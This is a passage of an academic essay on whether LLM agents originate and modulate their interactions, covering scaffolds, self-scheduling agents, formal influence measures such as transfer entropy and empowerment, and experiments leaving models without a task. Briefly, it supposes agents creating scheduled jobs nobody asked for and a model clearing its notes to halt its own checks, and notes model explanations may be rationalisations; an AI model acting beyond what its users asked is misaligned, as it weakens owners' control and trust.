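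Tools contribute the most to modulation, because they let the model's output determine both what it affects and what it receives next. Barandiaran and Almendros say that tools define the "bodies", interfaces and environments of these systems. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services, and other companies adopted it quickly. Such a connection can change what a system can modulate without changing the model. For example, a model that could only talk about a user's calendar can move appointments once it is connected to that calendar.

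When several agents work together, one model may instruct others or select the best of their results. Each helper then starts because another model called it, but the first instruction still comes from outside the group.

None of the five extensions starts an interaction from nothing. The list does not include timers, but a timer can count as a tool if the scaffold lets the model set one.

Barandiaran and Almendros also note that mistakes can accumulate in a loop, whereas in a chat the user keeps steering the conversation and ignores wrong answers. Their example is a cake recipe carried out with 98% accuracy that still ends with a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge instead of the oven. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and nobody corrects anything, the chance of fifty correct steps in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. They count this among the limitations of such systems,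 and it does limit performance. The user's absence also matters for asymmetry, because a user who corrects the chat is also modulating it. Without the user, the system's own output determines more of what happens, including what goes wrong.

### Control inside and outside the model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) offers a more general way to divide up control. It describes today's agents as a learned core (the model) joined to an engineered runtime (roughly the scaffold). The name alludes to Descartes's separation of mind and body, but the claim is about software design. The core outputs text, and the runtime turns that text into actions. The runtime also holds the permissions, the rules for retrying failed steps and for stopping, and the format of stored memories. The model can take any of these into account only if the runtime writes them into its context.

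In the paper's terms, control is exogenous when functions like these lie outside the learned model, and endogenous when the model performs them itself. If a web search fails, for example, the runtime might repeat it by a fixed rule, or the model might read the error message and try different search words. Both would look like persistence to an outside observer.

OpenClaw's *Manage automations* documents a clear case of exogenous control. When a recurring job keeps failing, the program waits 30 seconds before retrying, then 60 seconds, then 5, 15 and 60 minutes. It follows this schedule regardless of what is in the model's context. The schedule sustains the activity, but Barandiaran and colleagues would be unlikely to accept such an isolated mechanism as the system's own modulation. Endogenous control is more likely to meet the stricter version of their condition, because the model's response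 to a failure can depend on everything else in the task.

*The Cartesian Cut* contrasts this design with the brain, where newer circuits mostly adjust and coordinate older ones, and signals about arousal or error are continuously available to the parts that control behaviour. In an agent scaffold, everything that passes between the core and the runtime must be text. As a result, small changes to a prompt or to the format of a tool call can alter the behaviour considerably, and a model may look less capable than it is until somebody improves the software around it. So a model that fails to modulate its interactions in one scaffold might still succeed in another.

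Training also changes which steps the model controls and which the scaffold controls. A model that developers reward for completing multi-step tasks can learn to choose tools, decide when to stop, and recover from errors, where engineers previously had to write these behaviours into the scaffold. According to the paper, this shift towards endogenous control is likely to continue unless somebody works against it. Companies also sell models and scaffolds as a single product, which hides the division from the user but does not remove it.

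An enactivist could object that such a habit is not the model's own, because a company put it there. As with the sheepdog, that objection concerns norms, whereas asymmetry depends on where a change in the coupling comes from when it happens.

*The Cartesian Cut* does not recommend moving all control inward, and describes an alternative in which models only advise and people keep the power to act. Even then, it warns, a model can exert control through its advice, because shaping people's beliefs and options also shapes what they do. A model without tools might therefore modulate its interactions quite strongly if people listen to it.

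### Control points in four designs

Who controls each step also depends on the kind of product. The table below compares an ordinary chatbot, a task loop like the one that repaired the login code, an agent that runs on a timer or in response to events, and an agent that can schedule its own runs.

| Control point | Chatbot | Task loop | Agent on a timer or event feed | Agent that schedules its own runs |
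|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | User's message | User's message, then tool results | Clock or outside event that a person selected | A person at first, then times the model has set |
| Next step | Model, within a reply | Model | Model, starting from a stored prompt | Model, starting from a stored prompt or notes that it may be able to edit |
| Tool choice | No tools in the simplest case | Model, from the scaffold's list | Model, from the scaffold's list | Model, from a list that includes the scheduler |
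| Memory | Scaffold resends the conversation | Scaffold keeps the history of the task | Scaffold, sometimes with notes that the model can edit | Scaffold stores notes that the model writes for later runs |
| Next wake-up | User | User | Clock or event | Model, within the scaffold's limits |
| Stopping | Model ends each reply | Model, unless a cap or an evaluator intervenes | Model ends each run, a person ends the series | Model can end the series, and the scaffold may end it after a set time |
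| Permissions | Developer | People, through the scaffold | People, through the scaffold | People, through the scaffold |

OpenClaw's half-hourly check runs on a timer. Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, also uses one: its "heartbeat" repeats one instruction at an interval the user sets. Other systems react to events. Anthropic lets tasks in its cloud start when something happens on GitHub, such as a change to a project's code. Claude Code and Hermes also let the agent do some of its own scheduling.

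Most of the increase in what a model can modulate comes when it gets tools, in the step from chatbot to task loop. Adding a timer to a task loop changes what starts each run, but the model chooses the steps within a run much as before. This agrees with the 2009 definition, which does not treat starting an interaction as special.

People control the permissions in all four designs. In OpenClaw, the agent can manage every scheduled job on an installation only when an authenticated administrator asks it to, and the program's authorisation for each operation expires after 60 seconds. Reid and colleagues describe checkpoints where a scaffold waits for a person's approval. They say these checkpoints govern the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it can decide on and execute actions independently. An owner can increase or reduce autonomy in this sense, whereas autonomy in the enactivist sense depends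 on how a system is organised.

Permission limits do not by themselves disqualify a system as an agent, just as gravity does not disqualify a diver. But gravity stays the same, whereas an owner may change an AI agent's permissions several times a day. People in the AI agent's environment regularly modulate its coupling with that environment, so the asymmetry is less one-sided than it is for a bacterium.

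### Agents that choose when to run next

Claude Code has a command that repeats a prompt at intervals. Anthropic says that if the user specifies an interval, the program uses it. Otherwise, Claude picks a delay between one minute and one hour after each run, depending on what it has found. It tends to choose short delays while the computer is finishing a build (turning source code into a working program) and longer ones when nothing is pending. Claude can also end the repetition.

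This resembles the heater that changes its own gain. Suppose a build fails at a random moment. If the model runs every hour, it takes 30 minutes on average before the failure can affect it. If it runs every minute, the average delay is 30 seconds. The interval is a condition of the coupling because it determines how quickly the state of the build can affect the agent, and the model changes this interval. In equation 3, S would be the state of the model and its context, p the interval, and Δp the change in the interval, perhaps minus 59 minutes.

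One could still restore the symmetry by redescribing the interval as a variable, as with the heater's gain. But the heater also failed the ban on isolated modules, and that objection is much weaker here because the delay can depend on anything in the context, such as a reviewer's comment that she will look at the code after lunch. Claude Code prints the reason for each delay, but this is weak evidence of what produced the delay. As *The Cartesian Cut* notes, a model's written explanations may be plausible rationalisations.

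Claude can also avoid repeated checking by running a background script that passes each line of its output to the model. If the model chooses what the script watches, it chooses which outside events can interrupt it. An event that interrupts the model is still an outside trigger, but it does so only because of something the model set up earlier.

The scaffold limits all of this. If a run ends without setting a new time or stopping the series, the program schedules one more run about 20 minutes later, and ends the series if that run doesn't set a time either. Every series expires after seven days. When the user supplies no prompt, Claude Code uses a standard one that has Claude continue unfinished work, look after the current code changes, and otherwise tidy up, but doesn't allow new initiatives beyond that. Hermes has similar limits. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* states that runs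 in a self-paced loop are between one and fifteen minutes apart, and that the program ends the loop after 100 runs unless the user changes the setting.

Hermes can also create, pause, edit and remove its scheduled jobs. Nous Research presents this as a convenience for users, who can ask for a job in plain language. When a user asks for a summary every morning at seven, the model creates the job, but the user is the more obvious source of the schedule. The same tool would let the model create a job that nobody asked for, and we can only learn how often agents do that by observing them.

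OpenClaw lets its agents edit a small part of their own scaffold. Each scheduled job can have private notes, which the program adds to the context at every run. According to OpenClaw, the agent can change the notes of its own job during a run but has no access to other jobs. If the model adds "see whether the landlord has replied", that line becomes part of its instructions at the next run, half an hour later. This is a fairly literal case of what Barandiaran and Almendros described as models "rewriting the landscape they roll through".

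The default job skips a check if its list of notes is explicitly empty so, judging from these rules, a model could prevent its own later checks by clearing the list. This would satisfy the most lenient form of the 2009 condition, the ability to halt a coupling, at least for that job. The model could not undo the change, because it would no longer run on that schedule. Somebody would have to write to it or add a note.

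### Whether the timer belongs to the agent

In the timer design, the model doesn't set the clock, so there is a good argument that the clock is just another outside trigger. Hermes delivers the heartbeat as an ordinary user message, and only between turns, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. The model would receive the same text if the owner typed the instruction every ten minutes. Nobody would say the agent had started anything in that case, and it is hard to see why replacing the owner with a clock should change that.

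A fixed timer runs at the same rate whatever the model has found or done. Counting the clock as part of the system, which the owner is not, does not give the rest of the system any influence over it, so the 2009 exclusion of isolated modules still applies.

But organisms depend on pacemakers too. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem, known as central pattern generators, produce the rhythms of walking and breathing. Evolution produced these rhythms and no animal chose them, yet we still say that a dog walks across the room. So a system can't be disqualified just because something else set its timing.

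The comparison works less well for a timer that never changes. The rest of the dog's nervous system constantly adjusts its walking rhythm, so the dog speeds up when it sees a cat. A timer set to check an inbox every half hour keeps that interval even when urgent emails are arriving. A self-paced loop is closer to the dog in this respect, since what the model finds in one run affects when the next one happens.

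But some biological pacemakers are also quite independent. A heart can keep beating for a while outside the body because its pacemaker cells need no signal from the brain. We don't normally think of a heartbeat as something a person does, and the fact that a person's actions depend on it doesn't lead us to deny that those actions are their own. It seems sensible to treat a fixed timer the same way. It keeps the system running but isn't one of the system's actions, and whether the system modulates anything depends on what happens during the runs.

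On this treatment, the heart and the timer still differ in one way. The body produces and maintains the heart, whereas a software company wrote the timer and the owner's computer runs it. An enactivist can reasonably say that this makes the heart part of the organism in a way that the timer is not part of the agent. But this argument is about individuality, and it would apply equally to the model's weights.

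Event feeds are less of a problem. A GitHub message that activates an agent is an outside trigger, like the longer days that prompt birds to migrate.

### A proposal to combine architectures

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) take a more hopeful view of scaffolds in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, they define agents as systems that things can be up to. On their account, an agent acts on the basis of its history, the actions available to it and its environment, and its actions in turn change all three. Any system needs something to set it moving, which they take to be a goal that comes from its designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". Agents differ from other systems because they form new goals along the way. For instance, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack open food with a stone may start trying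 the stone on everything it finds.

They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents in this sense, but that two existing scaffolds each had part of what an agent needs. One was Park and colleagues' "generative agents", characters in a simulated town, each with its own log of events. A program retrieves relevant entries from the log, and the model uses them to plan the character's day and draw conclusions about its habits. When the researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, it invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans. These characters have a history, but they can act only within the simulation.

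The other scaffold was Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built around GPT-4. It can search the web, read technical documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment. It planned a chemical reaction from a short request and then carried it out in a real laboratory. After each experiment, however, it returns to its initial state with no memory of what happened. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose giving a system like Coscientist the kind of memory the generative agents have, along with the ability to write new tools or learn to use them. They think such a system should count as a potential realisation of agency.

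Several 2026 systems look rather like this. OpenClaw and Hermes have tools that act on real accounts, and OpenClaw keeps notes between runs. It is less clear whether their histories shape them as much as the proposal requires. Much of the control over memory also lies outside the model, since the scaffold stores the text and often selects what to retrieve. In Park and colleagues' simulation, characters sometimes received the wrong memory or only part of the right one.

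Meeting this standard would not show that a system meets the 2009 conditions, or vice versa. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms are agents in their sense, because a cell's reactions depend on what kind of cell it is, not on what it has learned as an individual. The bacterium, Barandiaran and colleagues' model example of an agent, therefore fails Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test.

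Still, the emphasis on individual history helps with the question of asymmetry. Suppose two people install the same assistant, and after a year each copy has its own notes and jobs. The same half-hourly prompt may lead one copy to follow up on an unpaid invoice and the other to do nothing. Since the prompt is the same for both, the difference comes from what each system has stored. The more of that material the system wrote itself, the stronger the case that the system is a source of what happens next.

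An agent's history needs a starting point, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil regard supplying one as one of the main obstacles. Each character in the simulated town started from a human-written paragraph about its job, relationships and temperament. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that a similar text could give an artificial agent its role and values, but they worry that too much detail would hinder its development as an individual. The more the text prescribes, the more of the agent's later behaviour comes from whoever wrote it.

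## Formal tests of who drives an interaction

Attributing each step of an agent's run to the user, the model or the scaffold takes judgement, and people can disagree about the result. Researchers have proposed several formal tests that might settle these disagreements. Some change what a system's actions do and check whether the system adapts. Others measure, in bits, how strongly two systems influence each other.

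### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

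Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse reaches the intended square with probability only 0.25. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change through repeated trials will go left. The experimenter must also check that the consequences are what makes the mouse adapt. If its choice no longer affected where it ended up, moving the cheese should no longer change the choice.

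Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies all the decisions and goals in a system if five assumptions hold. One is that agents always choose the best policy available to them, which people and language models often fail to do.

### Fixed weights and the training behind them

If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The policy is frozen after training and generally won't adapt, so it is not an agent. The training process is an agent because it would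 have produced a different policy in a different environment.

They do not discuss language models. A model's weights are also fixed after training, but the same result may not follow, because a model's behavior also depends on its context. Suppose a developer swaps two commands in a mail tool, so that "archive" deletes a message and "delete" archives it. Like the thermostat, a model with no information about the swap will get the wrong result: it will use "archive" on messages it should keep, and lose them. If the developer adds a sentence about the swap to the context, a current model with the same weights will probably use "delete" on those messages instead.

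Whether this is a change of policy depends on what we mean by "policy". If we mean the complete rule from contexts to outputs, only the context has changed. If we mean the way the model handles mail in this installation, the policy changed because the effects of the commands did. The second definition seems fairer. A long enough rule, from everything a person has experienced to what they do next, might never change either, yet Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they adapt once somebody tells them what has changed. An agent scaffold with memory has a stronger case than a bare model, because the model could discover that archived messages had disappeared, save a note and use the other command in later runs, without anyone explaining the swap.

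The training process passes the test more easily, because developers who rewarded a model for completing tasks with the swapped commands would get a model with different habits. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This fits the enactivist claim that a model's apparent purposes come from its training. But the training ended before the model opened this mailbox, so the training process can't modulate the model's interaction with it.

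The test also detects adaptation to consequences rather than interactional asymmetry, and such adaptation has more to do with norms than with being a source of activity. A Parkinson's tremor fails the test because it would continue unchanged if shaking had quite different effects, yet it meets the asymmetry condition in the 2009 table. A language model could therefore fail the test and still meet the asymmetry condition.

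### Measuring influence in bits

The other tests need only a record of how two systems behave over time. In the oldest idea, named after the economist Clive Granger, one system counts as influencing another if the pasts of both systems together predict the other's future better than the other's past alone. A system has *Granger autonomy* to the extent that its own past helps to predict its future beyond what its environment's past already predicts.

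*Transfer entropy* expresses Granger's idea in bits and does not assume that the relationship is linear. In its simplest form, the transfer entropy from X to Y is

H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y's next state, first when we know only Y's last state and then when we also know X's. *Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, adds up the same kind of reduction over a whole interaction and takes the full history into account.

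Suppose a system and its environment can each be in state 0 or 1. At every step, the environment copies the system's last state with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite state. The system copies the environment's last state with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes the opposite state. Someone who knows only the environment's last state can do no better than guess its next one, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. Knowing the system's last state as well reduces this to

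−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the transfer entropy from system to environment is about 0.53 bits. In the other direction, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.97 bits, and the transfer entropy is only about 0.03.

| Measure, in bits per step | System to environment | Environment to system |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, using only the last states | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Directed information, using the whole history | 0.51 | 0.01 |

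The figures in the second row are lower because each side's own earlier states carry a little information about its future. The environment's state two steps ago can affect its current state through the system, so the two states are equal with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The transfer entropy above counts this information as coming from the system, although the environment's own past already contained it.

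The system has by far the greater influence on either measure, yet its Granger autonomy is zero. Each side copies the other and ignores its own past, so once we know the environment's past, the system's past doesn't help predict what it will do.

### Dominance without modulation

Neither result shows that the system meets the 2009 condition, which requires a system to change the terms of the interaction. Here those terms are the two copying probabilities, which never change. The system is like the heater with a fixed gain, except that it affects its environment more strongly than the environment affects it.

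A system can also modulate an interaction that its environment dominates. Suppose the probabilities are swapped, so that the system copies the environment with probability 0.9 and the environment copies the system with probability 0.6. Suppose also that whenever the system has been in state 1 three times in a row, it ignores the environment for the next three steps and takes a state at random. Over a long record, the environment still has much more influence than the system. But the system now sometimes switches off that influence, depending on its own state, which is what equation 3 of the 2009 definition describes. Barandiaran and colleagues made a similar point with their example of a diver.

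A researcher could use the same tools to look for modulation by measuring influence separately for different states of the system. In the last example, the environment's influence falls from about half a bit to zero after three 1s in a row. If one side's influence regularly changes after the other side does something, that is evidence of modulation, whichever side has more influence on average. For example, after a chatbot asks which Georgia the user means, the word "country" influences the reply far more than it did before. The method would still not distinguish a modulated parameter from one more coupled variable, because that depends on how one describes the system.

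### Plasticity and empowerment

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use directed information to define two properties of an agent. Empowerment, an older idea in AI research, is the influence of the agent's actions on what it later observes. Plasticity is the influence of what it observes on its later actions. In one of their examples, a mouse can visit a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever's control over the light increases from room to room until it is complete in the last. Plasticity is greatest in the first room and empowerment in the last. They prove that the sum of the two over the same period has an upper limit, so no agent can have the maximum of both.

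The paper also suggests that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. An alarm clock fails this test because its output depends only on how much time has passed. The same is true of a fixed timer on its own, so it can't be the agent here, whatever it starts.

However, this criterion cannot express an asymmetry. Abel and colleagues define both agents and environments as rules that turn a history into the next signal, so swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Therefore, whenever a system passes, its environment passes too. This is the right result in poker, one of their examples, because each player's environment is another player. It is less attractive when the environment is a mailbox. One could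 compare the two quantities and call the more empowered side the agent, but that brings back the problem of dominance without modulation.

Another difficulty is that an agent that always does the same thing after the same history has zero measured empowerment, however much it changes its surroundings. Anyone who knows what it has observed also knows what it did, so its actions carry no extra information about what comes next. A model that always outputs the most probable token could switch every light in a building on and off and still have zero empowerment. Abel and colleagues usually avoid this by taking the maximum over a set of possible agents. Empowerment then measures what some agent in that position could do, which is a sensible quantity but describes the position more than the particular system in it.

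Lucas and Precup (2026) give an example of zero empowerment in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*. They derived a method for finding the policy with the most plasticity and tried it in a tiny environment with two states and two actions. The resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The policy was deterministic, so its zero empowerment doesn't mean that its actions had no effects. In a larger test, a simulated agent had to choose between a room where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random place. The agent that maximised plasticity went to the random room, which suggests that being open to influence is not worth much by itself.

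*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a way to estimate empowerment from text. Different sentences can describe the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", but simple counting treats them as two states. Song and colleagues instead trained a network to represent observations and actions as short lists of numbers, then estimated how much information an action gives about the state a random number of steps later. They tested the method in grid games and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the true values. The estimates ranked situations in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

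Agents enclosed by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, agents with an open route had more, and agents that could push the boxes had the most. Higher empowerment also correlated with better average performance, including in web browsing and tool use. This is good evidence that the outputs of language-model agents affect what happens to them later, unlike those of a strictly reactive system.

But Song and colleagues wanted to measure capability, and they estimate only how much actions influence observations. A comparison would also require estimating how much observations influence actions in the same runs. Even then, it would show only which side dominates. Another limit is that moving the boxes changes the agent's score without changing the model.

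### The choice of variables

All these tests require someone to first choose a list of variables and a boundary between agent and environment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency therefore depends on a frame, meaning a set of such prior choices. They divide the 2009 definition into four conditions (having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to inputs) and argue that each depends on a choice.

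Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system originates its own actions depends on which causal variables one chooses, and they regard that choice as arbitrary. They rely on *Discovering Agents*, which had already noted that the result of its test depends on the variables included. In one of its examples, the variables are a designer's blueprint, the thermometer that results from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. If a modeller includes all three, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the test identifies the thermometer instead, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer.

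Whether an agent started an exchange can depend on whether we count its timer as part of the agent. Suppose a timer triggers OpenClaw to check its owner's mail at three in the morning, and the model warns the owner about a cancelled flight. If the timer is part of the agent, nothing outside the agent set off the check, so the agent started the exchange. If the timer is outside, the agent responded to a signal from its environment, much as a chatbot responds to a message.

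We could also add the owner's choice of interval as a variable. The owner is then the decision-maker, because an owner who found the checks useless would have chosen a longer interval. A modeller who left the owner out might notice that the interval varies with how useful the checks are, and would then identify the timer setting as a decision, just like the thermometer.

These descriptions all fit the same events, so the claim that the source depends on the variables is correct for what started the run. The choice of variables matters much less for what happened during the run, because the model's output determined which messages it opened and whether a warning went out, wherever we put the timer. The timer's placement hardly matters when an agent sets the time of its own next run. The agent has then changed how soon the mailbox can affect it, either directly, if the timer is inside the agent,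 or by changing its environment, if the timer is outside. In both cases, the change depends on the model and its context.

The argument for frame-dependence also doesn't fully support its conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim only that, in some cases, two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers about the source of action. In other cases, every plausible set could still give the same answer, and those cases would provide the best evidence of asymmetry. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

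Some frames are better than others, and one way to choose between them is by what they help us predict. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as a single agent when doing so successfully predicts what the group does. It examines a reinforcement learning design in which an actor picks the action that a critic rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Together they behave like one agent that aims at the reward, although neither part does so itself. Similarly, the evaluator model that sends Claude back to work might belong inside the agent's boundary if the pair's behaviour is easier to predict as the pursuit of one goal.

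Prediction alone is too weak a standard, though. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything is a rational agent if we suppose that it values every outcome equally. They exclude such cases by also requiring that an agent's behaviour differ between at least two settings.

Some social scientists reject the search for a measurable property altogether. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is relational, meaning that people attribute it to one another, and to machines, in social life. Whether something counts as an agent can then vary with the observer and the legal context, and is closely tied to who is accountable for what happened. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's remark that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured", which would make a figure such as 0.53 bits irrelevant. They also suspect that talk of increasingly "agentic" models helps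 companies shift blame onto their products. This worry is reasonable, and measuring influence can't determine who is accountable. But assigning responsibility for a deleted mailbox still requires knowing whether the owner, the scaffold or the model issued the command, and that doesn't depend on the observer.

### Agents that draw their own boundary

An enactivist would reply that the problem of frames arises only for things that aren't agents. A real agent draws its own boundary, which an observer has to find and can get wrong. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a bacterium's activity produces the membrane that separates it from the water, and that its organisation determines which chemicals in the water matter to it.

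This is a good answer for bacteria, but it doesn't settle which side of the boundary the timer is on. The timer, the model and the mail tool don't produce or maintain one another. If the owner deletes the timer, the weights are unaffected, and the model works as before when a message arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model is not the product of its own activity and is not even directly affected by it. So by the enactivist standard, the software has no boundary of its own. This implies that the software isn't an agent, but enactivists already believed that on grounds of individuality.

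A weaker version of the idea might help, in which a part of the scaffold belongs more to the system if it came from the system's earlier activity and shapes its later activity. Notes that the model has written and jobs that it has scheduled meet this standard, so a timer that the model set belongs to the system more than one that its owner installed. This gives us a reason to prefer one boundary to another without claiming that the software maintains itself as a cell does. It would not satisfy an enactivist, because the weights and the computer, which the system needs to run, still come entirely from outside it.

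### How an action begins

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, look for the place inside a system where an action begins, rather than at how the system separates itself from its environment. We can trace a movement from the muscles back to motor neurons and the motor cortex, and then further back without any obvious place to stop. They also object to models that treat agent and environment as two machines of the same kind, because nothing in such a model shows which one is the agent.

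They propose that an agent has two levels, each with its own laws. The lower level consists of continuous physical quantities, such as neural activity, the body and the environment. The upper level contains functions that the lower level determines, for example what two neural networks X and Y compute. It also has a list of index numbers that specifies an equation between these functions. The list might specify XY = YX, which means that applying the networks in either order gives the same result. The difference between the two sides is an error, and feedback changes the lower level until the error is small. Leaving out some inputs, the two laws are:

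next list = P(current list)

next physical state = p(current physical state, error under the current list)

The system settles once the error is close to zero. When P changes the list, this creates a new equation and a new error, and the system starts moving again. In this account, an action begins with that change. Ohmura and colleagues say that P plays the role of the "I", and that the model meets the asymmetry condition because only the upper level can set the equation.

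This is similar to equation 3, since changing the equation changes how the system will respond to everything else. It also has the advantage of describing a mechanism someone could build. But the two levels are independent partly because of how they are defined. The list has to be stored somewhere, in neurons or on a chip, and Ohmura and colleagues do not count that storage as part of the lower level's base. If we do count it, one longer rule describes the whole system, and we have the same problem as with the heater's gain.

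The 2009 definition also places the asymmetry between the system and its environment, whereas here it lies between two levels within the system, and the environment belongs to the lower one. A system that changed its own equations without affecting its dealings with the outside world would have the asymmetry between levels but not the one with its environment. A reasoning model that revises its plan before calling any tool is in roughly this position.

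Ohmura and colleagues do not test an AI system, but quite simple software seems to nearly fit their description. For example, a heating system could keep two rooms equally warm by day and switch at eleven each night to keeping the bedroom cooler. They would probably place it low on their scale, which runs from pursuing goals to switching between them, generating new ones, and finally fully determining one's own actions. But they concede that it is not yet clear how a system determines meaningful goals internally, so the difference between the heating system and a person again depends on norms.

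Their distinction between working towards a goal and replacing it is still useful for agent scaffolds. A model that keeps editing code until a failing test passes is reducing an error the user specified. If it then turned to something nobody had mentioned, the new goal would have come from its own output, even though the user started the run.

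## Experiments with agents that are given no task

Researchers can test whether a model comes up with goals that nobody mentioned by giving it no task and recording what it does. A model that only carries out instructions should do very little. Several groups have tried this since 2025, and the models usually do something. However, the transcripts can make the models look more independent than the set-up allows, because somebody still writes an opening prompt and a program still runs the model.

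### Eighteen runs of ten cycles

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models that were among the most capable then available, running each three times for ten cycles. Within a cycle, the model could reason, call tools and write a response. The scaffold then immediately started the next cycle, with the model's earlier messages and reasoning in the context and its last response serving as a private note.

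The model had two kinds of tool. One kind let it write, read, list, search and delete named memories in a store. The other sent a message to a human operator, whose reply came back as the result of the tool call. The operator gave only minimal answers and could not message the model first. The model could not run code or act on anything else outside the scaffold.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In some, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In others, it formed hypotheses about its own workings and tested them. In the rest, it wrote philosophical reflections on its own nature.

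| Model | Projects | Self-inquiry | Reflection on its own nature | Messages to operator, average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Total runs | 7 | 4 | 7 | |

In one project run, o3 took up ant colonies and devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones. It analysed a two-route version mathematically and wrote a Python simulation. It could not run the program, so it went through the code step by step and listed four bugs. In a self-inquiry run, Gemini predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Its first action was to read its own notes, so it recorded the prediction as false and then tried predicting only the type of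 action. One Opus run moved from the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same ship when all its planks are replaced to theories of consciousness.

Three of the six models each showed a single pattern in all their runs. If each run's pattern had been drawn at random with the overall frequencies in the table, the chance of three or more models doing this would be only about 3%, so the consistency is probably real. Similar runs were to be expected, though, because Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are drawn, at 0.2 or lower for every model. Even so, Grok produced all three patterns at a temperature of zero.

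Szeider also had each model rate all 18 histories on a ten-point scale, from no experience to something like a human's. The same history could get anything from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on what a model writes about its own activity, though it has no direct bearing on asymmetry.

### What the scaffold did in these runs

The prompt told the model, "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also said that there were no external triggers, that "all activity must originate from you", and that the model had to choose what to explore. These are instructions to act, so a model that simply complied would start something, and the runs can't show whether it would have done so without them. The statement about triggers was also partly untrue, because the scaffold triggered every cycle.

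The evidence that models sustain their own activity is better, though mixed. The scaffold ran ten cycles whatever the model wrote, and a model that had finished could not stop. No model tried to continue past the end of its session. But restarting a program ten times does not by itself produce ten stages of work on one algorithm. Although the scaffold kept the model running, the model sustained the project by building on what it had written in earlier cycles.

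The message tool provides the best evidence of modulation. The operator could affect a run only after the model had sent a message, so the model's output determined when that channel was open. In equation 3 of the 2009 definition, p would represent whether the operator can add anything to the context. Going by the averages, o3 opened the channel twice in thirty cycles and Claude Sonnet 4 opened it 25 times. The operator's replies could affect a run considerably. In one Opus run, the operator remarked that their exchange was not an infinite game because the operator was mortal, and the model then wrote at length about finitude and meaning.

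However, Szeider set the rule that the operator could not write first, whereas in most products a user can interrupt at any time. The rule let the model start an exchange but not its environment, so part of the asymmetry came from the experiment's setup rather than from anything the model did. A model that does a lot alone may also have little interaction to modulate. The o3 runs look the most self-directed, but the model sent almost no messages, so there was hardly any interaction in them.

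### A small model that sets its own tasks

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent loop that includes choosing a task. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights. In each run, the program prompts the model to propose a task based on its long-term memory, a file it can write to. The model then works on the task by writing code and reading the results, and stores a summary for later runs. It can also list, read and write files in the folder that contains its own program. A user may suggest a task, which the model can refine or replace.

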